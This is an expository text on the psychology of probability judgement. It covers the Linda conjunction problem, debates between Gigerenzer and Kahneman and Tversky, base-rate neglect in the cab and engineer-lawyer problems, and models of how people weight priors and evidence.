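People who judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller" may not have made an error. Seeing the two options together, they might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, cites studies in which some 20% to 50% of participants read it that way, and for them choosing the feminist bank teller breaks no rule of probability.

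Even the upper figure is well short of 85%. The rating version was meant to remove this reading, since it makes sense to rate two statements separately even if one includes the other. The result barely changed, but participants still saw both statements, so some may have contrasted them. A better test gave each person only one of the statements about bank tellers, so those who rated "bank teller" had no feminist alternative to contrast it with. The average rating was 3.3 for "bank teller" and 4.5 for "bank teller and active in the feminist movement".

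Doctors made the same mistake even when the instructions ruled out reading a single symptom as the patient's only one. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank, by probability, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have, and reminded them that she could have more than one. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical symptom and an unusual one above the unusual one. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one.

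Another objection is that "probable" can mean plausible or believable in everyday speech. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that listeners expect what they are told to be relevant. Linda's biography would be irrelevant if the question were only about mathematical probability, because the conjunction rule alone would answer it. Participants therefore conclude, they say, that the question is about how well the statements fit her. In the study, 18 students in Munich ranked the statements and then explained "probability" as if to someone who did not know the word. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical meaning.

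The sample is small, and the students explained the word after they had answered. Someone who had judged by resemblance without realising it might also describe the task as judging what was plausible. Both sides agree that many people answered a question about fit, but they disagree about whether people thought that was the question or answered it without realising they had switched questions.

Bets help to separate these possibilities, because a person who wants to win has a reason to choose the more probable event whatever the word means. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up:

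- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The second sequence is the first with a green added at the start, so it can never appear without the first. But the second has a larger share of greens, which makes it look more like the output of a mostly green die. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose the second sequence. Few of those interviewed had noticed that one sequence contained the other. The question did not use the word "probable", so confusion about its meaning can't easily explain their mistake.

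Tversky and Kahneman called a judgment a fallacy if people would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. Most of the 24 doctors who discussed their answers seemed surprised and dismayed. Students were less contrite, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

Gigerenzer also denies that the conjunction rule is a general standard for statements about one person. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no mathematical meaning. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, reply that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call the opposite claim a mistake. Gigerenzer answers that someone asked about a dying patient could sensibly say that death within the week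 is more likely, if they thought they were choosing between this week and the rest of the year. But that person has understood the question differently, so the example gives no reason to reject the rule when the person asking and the person answering understand the question in the same way.

### Testing the word "and"

Another explanation from Ralph Hertwig was that "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. The combined group would then be larger than the group of bank tellers. He and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design experiments together with the help of an arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the experiments. Hertwig also maintained that asking for counts would remove the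 conjunction effect, so participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to a group. He predicted that the effect would disappear with unambiguous wording such as "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

A second character, James, is the son of a musician and a painter. He dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. He sounds like an artist but not like a Republican.

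Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,032 Americans recruited online (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates, out of 100, from all four experiments.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | 2021 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
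| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

Hertwig's best evidence comes from the second experiment. The estimate for "Republicans and artists" was 42.7, close to the 45.1 that people gave for artists alone, as we would expect if many were counting everyone in either group. When the wording changed to "and are", the estimate fell to 20.0, almost exactly the figure for Republicans alone. Results for the Linda problem changed in the same way. However, the new wording made little difference in the first and third experiments.

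The replication was much larger and supports Kahneman's position on the Linda problem. People gave nearly twice as high an estimate for the combined group as for bank tellers, and the wording "and are" did not reduce that estimate. An ambiguous "and" therefore cannot be the main reason for the Linda effect. The effect also persisted when people were asked for counts and each person saw only one version.

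The replication found no conjunction effect for James. This is hard to explain by representativeness, because "artist" suits him and should have raised the estimate for the conjunction. People may think that Republicans are seldom artists, and Tversky and Kahneman had noticed that the error becomes rare when two traits clash, as in "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby". But they also described the stereotypes of bank teller and feminist as mildly incompatible, and that pair does produce the error. Unless someone measures how badly two traits clash before the experiment, this explanation can account for James only after the fact.

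### Fast answers and slow corrections

People made far fewer errors on some versions of the Linda problem than on others, and attribute substitution alone does not explain why. Kahneman and Frederick also distinguished two kinds of thinking. System 1, which is fast and automatic, produces the impression that Linda is a feminist bank teller. System 2, which is slow and deliberate, may accept that impression, adjust it or replace it with an answer based on a rule.

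When people could not compare the two statements directly, those who had studied statistics answered much like those who had not. The trained group did better only when the comparison was easy to see. Training seems to have helped people correct their first impression without changing the impression itself.

In a 1996 paper, Kahneman and Tversky reported a similar contrast among Stanford students, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda belonged to certain groups. Of 36 students who gave figures for both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Among students who gave a figure for only one of these groups, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the second comparison had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a drug trial can show one drug to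 be better than another even though no patient takes both.

In the simplest two-process account of base-rate neglect, the stereotype comes to mind at once and the base rate matters only if a person stops to think. If this is right, people who answer from the stereotype should show no sign of having noticed that it conflicts with the base rate.

In a 2008 study, Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic gave people problems in which a description conflicted with the group sizes. In a typical problem, a researcher picks one person at random from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and the description fits the stereotype of an engineer. The prior odds on an engineer are 1 to 199, so "engineer" is the better answer only if the description is more than 199 times as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer. Most people still chose the stereotype, and when they thought aloud they seldom mentioned the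 group sizes. But they took longer than on problems in which the description and the group sizes agreed, and they recalled the sizes better in a surprise memory test. They had apparently sensed that something was wrong, even if they could not identify it.

Gordon Pennycook, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler found in 2012 that this slowing did not occur with moderate base rates, such as the 70 to 30 of the original engineer-lawyer study. People may therefore sense the conflict at 995 to 5 but miss it when the base rates are less extreme.

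Pennycook and Valerie Thompson, also in 2012, questioned the idea that using a base rate takes effort. Their participants estimated a probability from a description, with or without a base rate. Base rates changed the answers even when people were told to answer intuitively, and adding them did not slow people down. In a 2014 study with Dries Trippas and Simon Handley, they told people to answer some problems from their beliefs about the person and others from the statistics. A conflicting base rate slowed the belief-based answers and made people less confident in them, about as much as a conflicting stereotype affected the statistical answers. Base rates should not have interfered with quick answers based on belief if they came to mind only through slow thinking.

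So both the stereotype and the base rate can come to mind quickly, though this may hold mainly for easy cases. With 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, people can see which group is larger without calculating. Participants in such studies also see many problems in the same form, which draws their attention to the numbers that change.

People can also notice a base rate without combining it with the description. When the two conflicted, Pennycook and Thompson found that answers tended to cluster near either the stereotype or the base rate. Neither cluster matches the answer Bayes' rule gives. If a description is 20 times as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer, the probability that the person in the 995-to-5 problem is an engineer is about 9%. Someone who relies on the base rate alone would say 0.5%, while someone who relies on the stereotype may say 90%.

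*When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023) shows that people can combine base rates with descriptions when given some help. Eighty students in Lisbon first estimated what percentage of each group would fit a description. The researchers then chose base rates that made the correct answer 25%, 50% or 75% according to each student's own estimates. A student who thought that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers would fit the description might read about a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers, which makes the probability that the person described is an engineer 25%. The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, respectively.

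Individual answers were much less accurate, off by about 20 percentage points on average. Students who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers made smaller errors, but their errors were more consistently in one direction. The problems also reminded the students of their own two percentages, a reminder that people judging Tom or Jack don't get.

### The charge of vagueness

Gigerenzer's broadest complaint is that representativeness, availability and anchoring "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when people use each one or what mental steps it involves, and too much because one of them will fit almost any result. A researcher can attribute the result to representativeness if people neglect the base rate, or to anchoring if they stay too close to it, as in Edwards's experiments. Gigerenzer compares such explanations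 to the doctor in Molière who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormative properties".

Kahneman and Tversky reply that representativeness "need not be defined a priori" because researchers can measure it, as they did with Tom W., and can reject the theory if rankings by resemblance and by probability differ. They add that Gigerenzer dismissed the Tom W. result because participants had no reason to think Tom was chosen at random, but ignored the study of the five boys, in which the instructions said that the selection was random. In a postscript, they compare their heuristics to the Gestalt rules of perception, such as the rule that people group similar shapes together. Psychologists have found those rules useful for decades, even though the rules don't predict how people will see every picture.

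Measuring resemblance answers part of the criticism. The resemblance rankings predicted how people would rank the statements about Linda by probability, including the surprising placement of "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", and Gigerenzer offered no other explanation for the estimates of students who saw only one of the two groups. But the match doesn't show what mental steps people take, and Gigerenzer is right that asking people to rate resemblance is no substitute for a model of how they judge it.

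His objection is strongest on when people rely on resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky said that this depends on the wording of the problem, the person's training and how visible the relevant rule is, but they did not say how much each matters. Their theory therefore gives no figure for how far a person will move towards the base rate in a new problem. It also did not predict that the effect would hold for Linda and fail for James.

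## When people do use base rates

When people know only a base rate, they use it, as participants in the engineer-lawyer study did for the man without a description. When they also have other evidence, their use of the base rate varies widely, even between problems with identical numbers. Jonathan Koehler reviewed the research in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996) and concluded that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on how the task is structured and presented. The small adjustment in the engineer-lawyer study fits both this conclusion and the label "neglect", so a more useful question is what makes people give base rates more weight.

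### Relevance and cause

Bar-Hillel argued that base rates seem irrelevant to people, and she developed this idea into a theory. In her theory, people first sort information by how relevant it seems. If one item seems more relevant than another, they use only that item, and they combine two items only if both seem equally relevant. An item tends to seem relevant if it concerns the particular case or describes a cause of the event. People consider how informative an item is only after this sorting, so weak evidence about the case can displace a very informative base rate.

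In one of her problems, people neglected a base rate in favor of a statistic that seemed causal. They were told that 80% of adults say they dream and 20% say they never do, and that in close to 70% of married couples the husband and wife give the same answer. Asked how likely it is that the husband of Mrs X, who never dreams, never dreams either, people typically said 70%. But if people chose their spouses without regard to dreaming, 64% of couples would be two dreamers (80% × 80%) and 4% two non-dreamers (20% × 20%), so 68% would match anyway. Mrs X's answer therefore barely changes the probability that her husband never dreams, which is about 20%. People seem to have taken the figure for couples as evidence that people tend to marry someone similar.

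If the theory is right, people should use a base rate more when it seems more relevant or when the competing evidence seems less relevant. The problems in this table test this prediction with the numbers from the standard cab problem, so the correct answer is always 41%.

| Problem | Base rate | Evidence | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cab problem | 15% of the city's cabs are Green | A witness who is right 80% of the time says "Green" | 80% |
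| Accident version | One of two equally large companies has 15% of the cab accidents | A witness who is right 80% of the time names that company | 60% |
| Motor problem | Motor B caused 15% of a pumping station's past breakdowns | A device that is right 80% of the time points to motor B | 40% |
| Intercom problem | 15% of the city's cabs are Green | The victim heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have | 48% |

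The accident version comes from Tversky and Kahneman, and the motor and intercom problems come from Bar-Hillel. The base rate suggests that one company's drivers are more careful in the accident version, and that one motor is more reliable in the motor problem. The intercom problem keeps the original base rate but replaces the witness with a detail with no obvious connection to causing an accident.

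The medians for the motor and intercom problems are close to the correct answer, but people may not have followed Bayes' rule. Individual answers varied widely, and someone who averaged 15% and 80% would answer 47.5%. Across seven problems of these two kinds, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%. The most common answer overall was still 80%, which 44 of 220 people gave. Bar-Hillel did not ask participants how relevant they found each item, and she acknowledged that she had no systematic theory of what makes information seem relevant. Her account therefore has some of the vagueness that Gigerenzer criticised in representativeness.

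Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a more exact causal account in 2007. They argued that people build a mental model of what causes what, fit the statistics into it and reason from it in a roughly Bayesian way. In their account, people go wrong when a statistic has no clear place in the model. In the mammogram problem, that statistic is the false positive rate, because nothing in the problem explains why a healthy woman would test positive. Krynski and Tenenbaum rewrote the problem so that a harmless cyst could cause a positive result, and more people answered correctly. Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney later found that the new version helped only people with good numerical skills.

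Two online experiments in 2020, with 799 participants in total, varied whether personality determined a person's job. They used problems like one about a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. Some participants imagined a society in which the government assigns jobs by personality test, and others imagined one in which it assigns them at random. When the personality description conflicted with the base rate, the first group followed the base rate less often than the second. Participants' answers to a separate question about whether they had felt pressure to respond in a particular way gave no sign that they were just trying to please the researchers.

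This result shows that people do not automatically trust a description, but it is weak evidence that they especially prefer causal information. If the government assigns jobs at random, personality is no evidence of a person's job, so relying on the base rate is also correct under Bayes' rule.

### Drawing the descriptions by hand

A population's base rate is a sound starting point for judging a case only if the case is roughly a random draw from that population. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) gives the example of guessing the job of a 50-year-old man met at a dean's birthday party. The share of men in each profession nationwide would be a poor basis for the guess, because a dean's guests are not a random sample of men. In the engineer-lawyer study, Kahneman and Tversky had written the supposedly random descriptions to fit stereotypes or to fit neither profession,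 and some participants may have suspected this.

Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore let participants do the drawing. They asked 97 students at the University of Constance to judge six descriptions, with either 30% or 70% engineers. About half read the usual instructions. For the others, an experimenter showed ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer, then folded them and shook them in an urn. The student drew one, and the experimenter unfolded it so that only the description was visible. (All ten sheets in an urn secretly carried the same description, which ensured that everyone judged the same six people.)

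Students who only read about the sampling gave an average probability of 47% for "engineer" when 30% were engineers and 57% when 70% were. Students who drew the sheets averaged 44% and 61%. The researchers calculated that Bayes' rule required a difference of about 28 points. The readers' difference was about 35% of that, and the drawers' was 63%. Drawing the sheets made the most difference for Dick, whose description favours neither profession. The readers gave him a 60% chance of being an engineer at the lower base rate and 61% at the higher one, while the drawers gave him 56% and 73%.

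The improvement may have other causes besides seeing the draw. The drawers took part one at a time and used a new urn for each description, which probably kept the base rate in their minds, while the readers filled in questionnaires in small groups. Even among the drawers, about 41% said they first compared the description with their image of each profession and considered the base rate only if that comparison did not give them an answer.

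The readers' ten-point difference was already twice the one in the original study. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions they used, four of which were of real people and less stereotyped. If a description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct answers for the two base rates are 93% and 99%, so even someone who follows Bayes' rule will show a difference of only six points. For a description that fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the difference should be 37 points. This makes the original five-point average a less reliable measure of neglect, but it cannot explain why the median for Dick was 50% in both of the original groups.

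A second experiment used football, which many Germans already thought about in terms of chances. In a typical problem, a team had won 10 of its 34 games in a season and was one goal ahead at half-time in a randomly chosen game. Students judged how likely it was that this game was one of the ten wins. The researchers gave 48 students problems with four base rates, from 7 to 19 wins, and three half-time results.

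The median answers closely fitted Bayes' rule, assuming that a one-goal lead is twice as common in games a team wins as in its other games. For the team with ten wins, the prior odds of winning are 10 to 24, so a lead raises them to 20 to 24, a probability of 45%. None of the 48 students ignored the base rates. Another 144 students, who each saw only one base rate, also used it.

Records from the 1985/86 season show that a one-goal lead was about three times as common in wins, which makes the answer 56%. The students had combined the numbers well but underestimated the strength of the evidence, as Edwards's participants had seemed to do with poker chips.

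Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the good performance to familiarity, since football fans revise their expectations at half-time every week. But a team's record also describes the team itself, as a history of breakdowns describes a motor, so Bar-Hillel's theory predicts the same result.

### Whether the stated base rate is the right one

Ignoring a base rate is a mistake only if it was the right prior for the case. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler objected that researchers apply Bayes' rule mechanically, without checking its assumptions or asking about participants' own assumptions and goals. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and people sometimes lose nothing by ignoring them because they duplicate other information people already have.

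The standard cab problem is open to this objection. It gives each company's share of the city's cabs, but the ideal prior would be each company's share of hit-and-run accidents at night. The two could differ if, for example, Green cabs worked more nights. In *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), a commentary on Koehler, Henry Kyburg suggests that people who disagree with the experimenter may often have a different reference class in mind, meaning they take the base rate from a different population. Levi's *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) distinguishes between being allowed to adopt a base rate as one's own probability and being required to. It also allows for people who have no exact probability.

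The objection gives another reason why people used the base rate in the accident version. That base rate concerns accidents, so it is a better prior as well as a more causal one. But people also used the citywide shares in the intercom problem, which are the same as those in the standard problem. Someone who rejected those shares as the wrong reference class should have rejected them in both problems.

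In 1983 Michael Birnbaum questioned the standard solution's assumption that the witness in the cab problem is right 80% of the time about each colour, whatever the mix of cabs. Bar-Hillel makes this assumption explicit, treating the hit rates of a witness or test as independent of the base rate. But a witness who knows that most cabs are Blue might say "Blue" when unsure and "Green" only when fairly confident.

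Signal detection theory can show how much this matters. It treats perception as a noisy impression that a person compares with a threshold. Suppose the court tested the witness with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, but on the street the witness sets the threshold to make as few mistakes as possible. On the theory's usual assumptions, the witness would recognise about 43% of Green cabs and mistake only 3% of Blue cabs for Green. A report of "Green" would be right about 71% of the time instead of 41%.

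An answer well above 41% can therefore be reasonable, but participants probably did not reach 80% this way. By the same calculation, a report of "Blue" would be right about 91% of the time, yet the typical answer was 80% whichever company the witness named. Birnbaum's point also does not apply to the mammogram problem, which gives the base rate and the test's accuracy for the same women, or to the suicide problem, which has no witness or test.

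Gigerenzer (1991) makes a broader objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that most so-called errors, including base-rate neglect, do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons, which he also gave in the dispute over Linda, is that frequencies differ from the probability of a single case. Birnbaum (2016) points out in his textbook chapter *Bayesian inference* that people use "probability" for both, and bet on unique events such as horse races as well as on dice. The objection also does not apply to the suicide problem, in which people were asked for a count and still neglected the base rate.

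Thomsen and Borgida, in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found much of Koehler's critique persuasive but argued for keeping both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Koehler replied in *Issues for the next generation of base rate research* that the commentators agreed in rejecting simple conclusions about a general fallacy. He thought it more constructive to identify when people give base rates more or less weight.

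### Learning from feedback

An experimenter can avoid the objections about reference classes and witnesses by drawing each case at random and using a test with fixed accuracy. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) did this and also studied whether experience corrects base-rate neglect. A computer picked one of 100 projects at random, 15 of them successes and 85 failures, and ran a test that was right 80% of the time for both successes and failures. Participants estimated the probability of success after a positive result and after a negative one, and could win $25 under a scheme that rewarded accuracy. The correct answers are 41% and 4%.

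In the first round, 56% of the 64 students who were given the base rate and the test's accuracy answered exactly 80% and 20%, as if half the projects were successes. Fewer than 5% gave the correct answers. The students completed 200 rounds in all, each with a new project. After each round they learned whether the project had succeeded, and a list of past outcomes stayed on the screen. Another 64 students did the same task but were never given the base rate or the test's accuracy.

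The average estimate after a positive result fell from 64% to 54% among students who had the numbers, and from 60% to 46% among those who didn't. The table also includes groups from follow-up experiments.

| Group | Average estimate after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Had the numbers | 54% |
| Never had the numbers | 46% |
| Had the numbers and learned that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Had the numbers and saw running totals | 44% |
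| Never had the numbers but saw running totals | 41% |

Over 200 rounds, a participant saw about 59 positive results on average. Someone who expected 80% of those projects to succeed would have predicted 47 successes, but the true probability implies about 24. Yet the students who had the numbers still thought, on average, that a project with a positive result was more likely to succeed than fail. By the last round, 34% of these students were within ten points of the answers that ignore the base rate, while 36% were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen.

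Having correct, relevant information had therefore left students further from the right answer. The gap came from those who had completely neglected the base rate in the first round. The other students with the numbers ended up, on average, about as accurate as those who never had them. Esponda and colleagues attribute the gap to misplaced confidence. Students without the numbers knew they were guessing, so they had a reason to study the outcomes, whereas those who had answered 80% thought they had already solved the problem.

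To test this, the researchers told another group after the first round if their answers were wrong, but not why or in which direction. This group's average fell to 43%. Those who had completely neglected the base rate at first averaged 45%, and the rest 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the people who neglected the base rate could learn from the outcomes once they had reason to doubt their answer.

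In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any point and see no more feedback, although this did not let them leave early. Only half of those with the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, and 4% saw all 200. Among those without the numbers, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. Stopping early was not always a sign of misplaced confidence. Participants who had the numbers but neglected the base rate stopped no sooner than the others who had them. Those others may have needed fewer rounds because they could use the numbers correctly.

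Running totals also helped. When the screen showed how often projects with positive results had succeeded so far, the group with the numbers ended at 44% and the group without them at 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Part of the difficulty had been keeping count of the outcomes.

Esponda and colleagues used a simple model to separate overconfidence from inattention. In the model, a person's estimate is a weighted average of their first answer, p₀, and the frequency of success they have observed, f:

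estimate = [η / (η + σn)] × p₀ + [σn / (η + σn)] × f

Here n is the number of relevant outcomes the person has seen, σ is the share of those they take in, and η is their confidence in their first answer, measured as the number of outcomes that would carry equal weight. To estimate η, the researchers assumed that people who saw running totals took in every outcome. For positive results, η was 4.2 and σ was 0.10 with the numbers, and η was 2.2 and σ was 0.18 without them.

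With 59 positive results and a success rate of 41%, the formula gives about 51% for the group with the numbers and 44% for the group without them. Both figures are slightly below the actual averages. If the first group had been as attentive as the second but kept its own level of confidence, its estimate would have been about 48%. By this calculation, inattention accounts for roughly half the gap between the groups, and the rest comes from greater confidence and a slightly higher starting point.

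A follow-up experiment with a different problem measured confidence directly, which the main experiment had not done. Participants and a computer voted between a sure $6 and a gamble that paid $10 or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it, and the computer did so only when it would pay $10, so voting for it could never cost a participant money. Many people missed this and chose according to how much risk they liked. Participants who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule rated their confidence in their first answer at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 for those who did not. In the last round, 57% of the informed group voted for the gamble, compared with 75% of the uninformed group. When a deliberately complicated description made informed participants less sure of themselves, 70% of them voted for the gamble, compared with 73% of the uninformed group.

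At the end of the main experiment, after both groups had seen summaries of further outcomes, everyone solved a new problem and was told its base rate (95%) and test accuracy (85%). The group that had previously worked without these numbers did worse, with 47% giving answers that almost completely ignored the base rate, compared with 25% of the group that had had the numbers throughout. Students without the numbers could learn the right answer to the old problem by counting how often a positive result meant success, without thinking about base rates. The other group could discover that their way of using the numbers was wrong, but few seem to have learned a fully correct one. On average, they put the probability of success after a negative result at 41%, when the correct answer was 77%.

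## Models of how prior and evidence are weighted

Perceived causes, wording and experience all change how much people use a base rate. To measure how much, researchers need a way to turn answers into weights. Many economists use a model from David Grether, who in 1980 published the first economics experiments on how people revise their beliefs. Grether's model adds two exponents to the odds form of Bayes' rule:

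posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᵃ × (prior odds)ᵇ

The exponent a is the weight on the evidence, and b is the weight on the base rate. If both are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. When a is below 1, a person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, as in the conservatism Edwards found. When a is above 1, they treat it as stronger. A value of b below 1 means base-rate neglect, which is complete when b is 0. A value of b above 1 would mean overweighting the base rate, which experiments seldom find.

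In the standard cab problem, 15% of the cabs are Green and the witness is right 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who gives the evidence full weight (a = 1) puts the probability that the cab was Green at 80% if the weight on the prior, b, is 0, at about 63% if b is 0.5, and at 41% if b is 1. Setting b to 0.5 replaces the prior odds of 15 to 85 with their square root, which is equivalent to assuming that about 30% of the cabs are Green.

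### Separating the two weights

A single answer cannot reveal both weights. Suppose someone answers 64%. If a is 1, then b must be about 0.47, and the person has given the base rate less than half its proper weight. But if b is 1, then a must be about 1.67, and the person has used the base rate correctly while trusting the witness as if the witness were right 91% of the time. Many other pairs fit too, as the logarithm of the formula makes clear:

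log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

A single answer gives one equation with two unknowns, a and b. Researchers can get around this by choosing problems in which one of the terms disappears. In Edwards's bookbag task, the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, so the prior odds were 1 and b had no effect. Edwards reported that most people who hear about eight red chips and four blue answer 70% or 80%, which puts a between 0.25 and 0.41.

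When the evidence favours neither hypothesis, as with the description of Dick in the engineer-lawyer study, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a has no effect. Both groups in that study gave the same median answer for Dick, so b was 0 for the typical participant.

A third method changes the base rate and keeps the evidence the same. The odds given by the two groups in the engineer-lawyer study should then differ by a factor of 5.44ᵇ, whatever a is. Their average answers of 50% and 55% imply that b was only about 0.12.

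*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) pooled the results of 16 papers on urn and bookbag problems in which participants saw the whole sample before answering.

| Weight | All experiments | Experiments that paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (a), equal base rates | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Evidence (a), equal base rates and a single draw | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Base rate (b) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

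All six estimates are below 1, and only the 0.86, from seven problems, is close enough to 1 for chance to explain the gap. On average, people underused both the evidence and the base rate. Benjamin points out that conservatism and base-rate neglect, which writers often treat as opposites, are compatible, because Bayes' rule requires each weight to be 1, not just that the two be equal.

The two errors can also mask each other, because they partly cancel when the evidence and the base rate point in opposite directions. Someone who gives both the witness and the base rate half their proper weight answers 46% when the witness names the smaller cab company, close to the correct 41%, but 83% when the witness names the larger one, well short of the correct 96%.

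The pooled weights do not explain the usual answer to the cab problem, which is 80%. The formula gives 48% with the single-draw estimate of a and the estimate of b from all experiments, and 61% with the estimates from the paid experiments. Weights estimated from urn problems evidently do not carry over to the cab problem, and even among urn problems, the weight on the evidence depends heavily on the amount of evidence.

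### Strength and weight of evidence

In their 1972 version of the bookbag task, Kahneman and Tversky asked about two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in one deck had an X, compared with one-third in the other. Different groups read about a sample drawn from one of the decks, and in every sample two-thirds of the cards had an X.

| Cards with and without an X | Correct answer | Median answer |
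|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

The correct answer depends on the difference between the two counts, which rises from 2 to 20. People seem to have based their answers on the proportion, which stays the same. By the same rule, drawing two Xs in two cards is exactly as informative as drawing 51 Xs in 100, though few people would guess it.

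Dale Griffin and Tversky (1992) called the extremeness of the proportion the strength of the evidence, and the size of the sample its weight. They gave students 12 problems with equal base rates and samples of 3 to 33. In such problems, the correct log odds are proportional to strength multiplied by sample size, where strength is the difference between the counts divided by the sample size. To measure how much each factor influenced people, Griffin and Tversky gave each one an exponent:

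log posterior odds = constant × (strength)ˢ × (sample size)ʷ

The exponents for strength and sample size should both be 1, but Griffin and Tversky reported 0.81 and 0.31. With an exponent of 0.31, doubling the sample raises a person's log odds by about 24%, when it should double them. When Benjamin recalculated the exponents from the published medians, he got 1.02 and 0.17, and Griffin could not trace the discrepancy. Benjamin's own pooled data give 0.85 and 0.41. The exact values are uncertain, but in all three analyses the exponent for sample size is less than half the exponent for strength.

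This helps to explain how people can react too little in one task and too much in another. In another study, Griffin and Tversky asked people to judge which of two rates had produced a sample of 12 in which an outcome occurred nine times. When the possible rates were 60% and 25%, the median answer was an 80% chance that the rate was 60%, while the correct answer was 99.8%. When the possible rates were 60% and 50%, the median was 75%, slightly above the correct 72%. People gave nearly the same answer to both problems, although the same sample was far weaker evidence in the second.

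Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler argue that people know in which direction to change their minds but not how far, so they infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. They tested this in settings including abstract experiments and sports betting markets. Lewis (2024) summarised their work for general readers in *Learn From It*.

### Noise and the pull towards 50%

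Another explanation is that people are unsure of their own calculations. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) describe a person who can only roughly work out the right answer and so moves towards a safe middle value, often 50%. Someone who moves halfway to 50% will answer about 74% when the correct answer is 97%, which looks like conservatism, and about 46% when it is 41%, which looks like mild base-rate neglect.

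In online experiments, Enke and Graeber asked more than 3,000 people to solve probability problems and then say how certain they were that the correct answer lay within a narrow range around their own. In more than 90% of problems that required combining a base rate with evidence, people expressed some doubt. The more doubtful they were, the closer their answers were to 50%, and the less those answers depended on the base rate and the evidence.

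Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder, for example by writing the base rate as an algebraic expression. People became less certain, and both conservatism and insensitivity to base rates increased. This is good evidence that a and b are not fixed traits, since the harder problems contained the same information. The results don't show whether doubt itself pulls answers toward the middle or is only a sign of rough calculation, which pulls them there instead. Enke and Graeber take no position on this.

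Noise cannot be the main reason people answer 80% in the cab problem. It pulls answers towards 50%, so it could raise an answer from 41% to 45% or 49%, but not to 80%.

### Urns and cabs with the same numbers

Researchers had mostly found conservatism in urn problems and base-rate neglect in story problems, but the two kinds of problem usually had different numbers. *How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same numbers for both. In the urn problem, which 480 people answered, a computer chose urn A with 25% probability or urn B with 75% probability, then drew a green ball from it. Urn A was 80% green and urn B was 20% green. In the cab problem, which another 199 people answered, 25% of the cabs were Green and a witness who was right 80% of the time said the cab was Green. The correct answer to both problems was 57%, and participants earned a bonus if they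 came within five points of it.

The average answer to the urn problem was about 52%, which suggests that people underreacted slightly to the evidence. But the answers clustered at three values. Many people said 25%, the base rate, many said 80%, the accuracy of the evidence, and another group said 50%. In the cab problem, far more people said 80% and almost nobody said 50%, so on average people overreacted to the evidence. When the same people solved both problems, much of the change came from individuals who gave the base rate for urns and the witness's accuracy for cabs.

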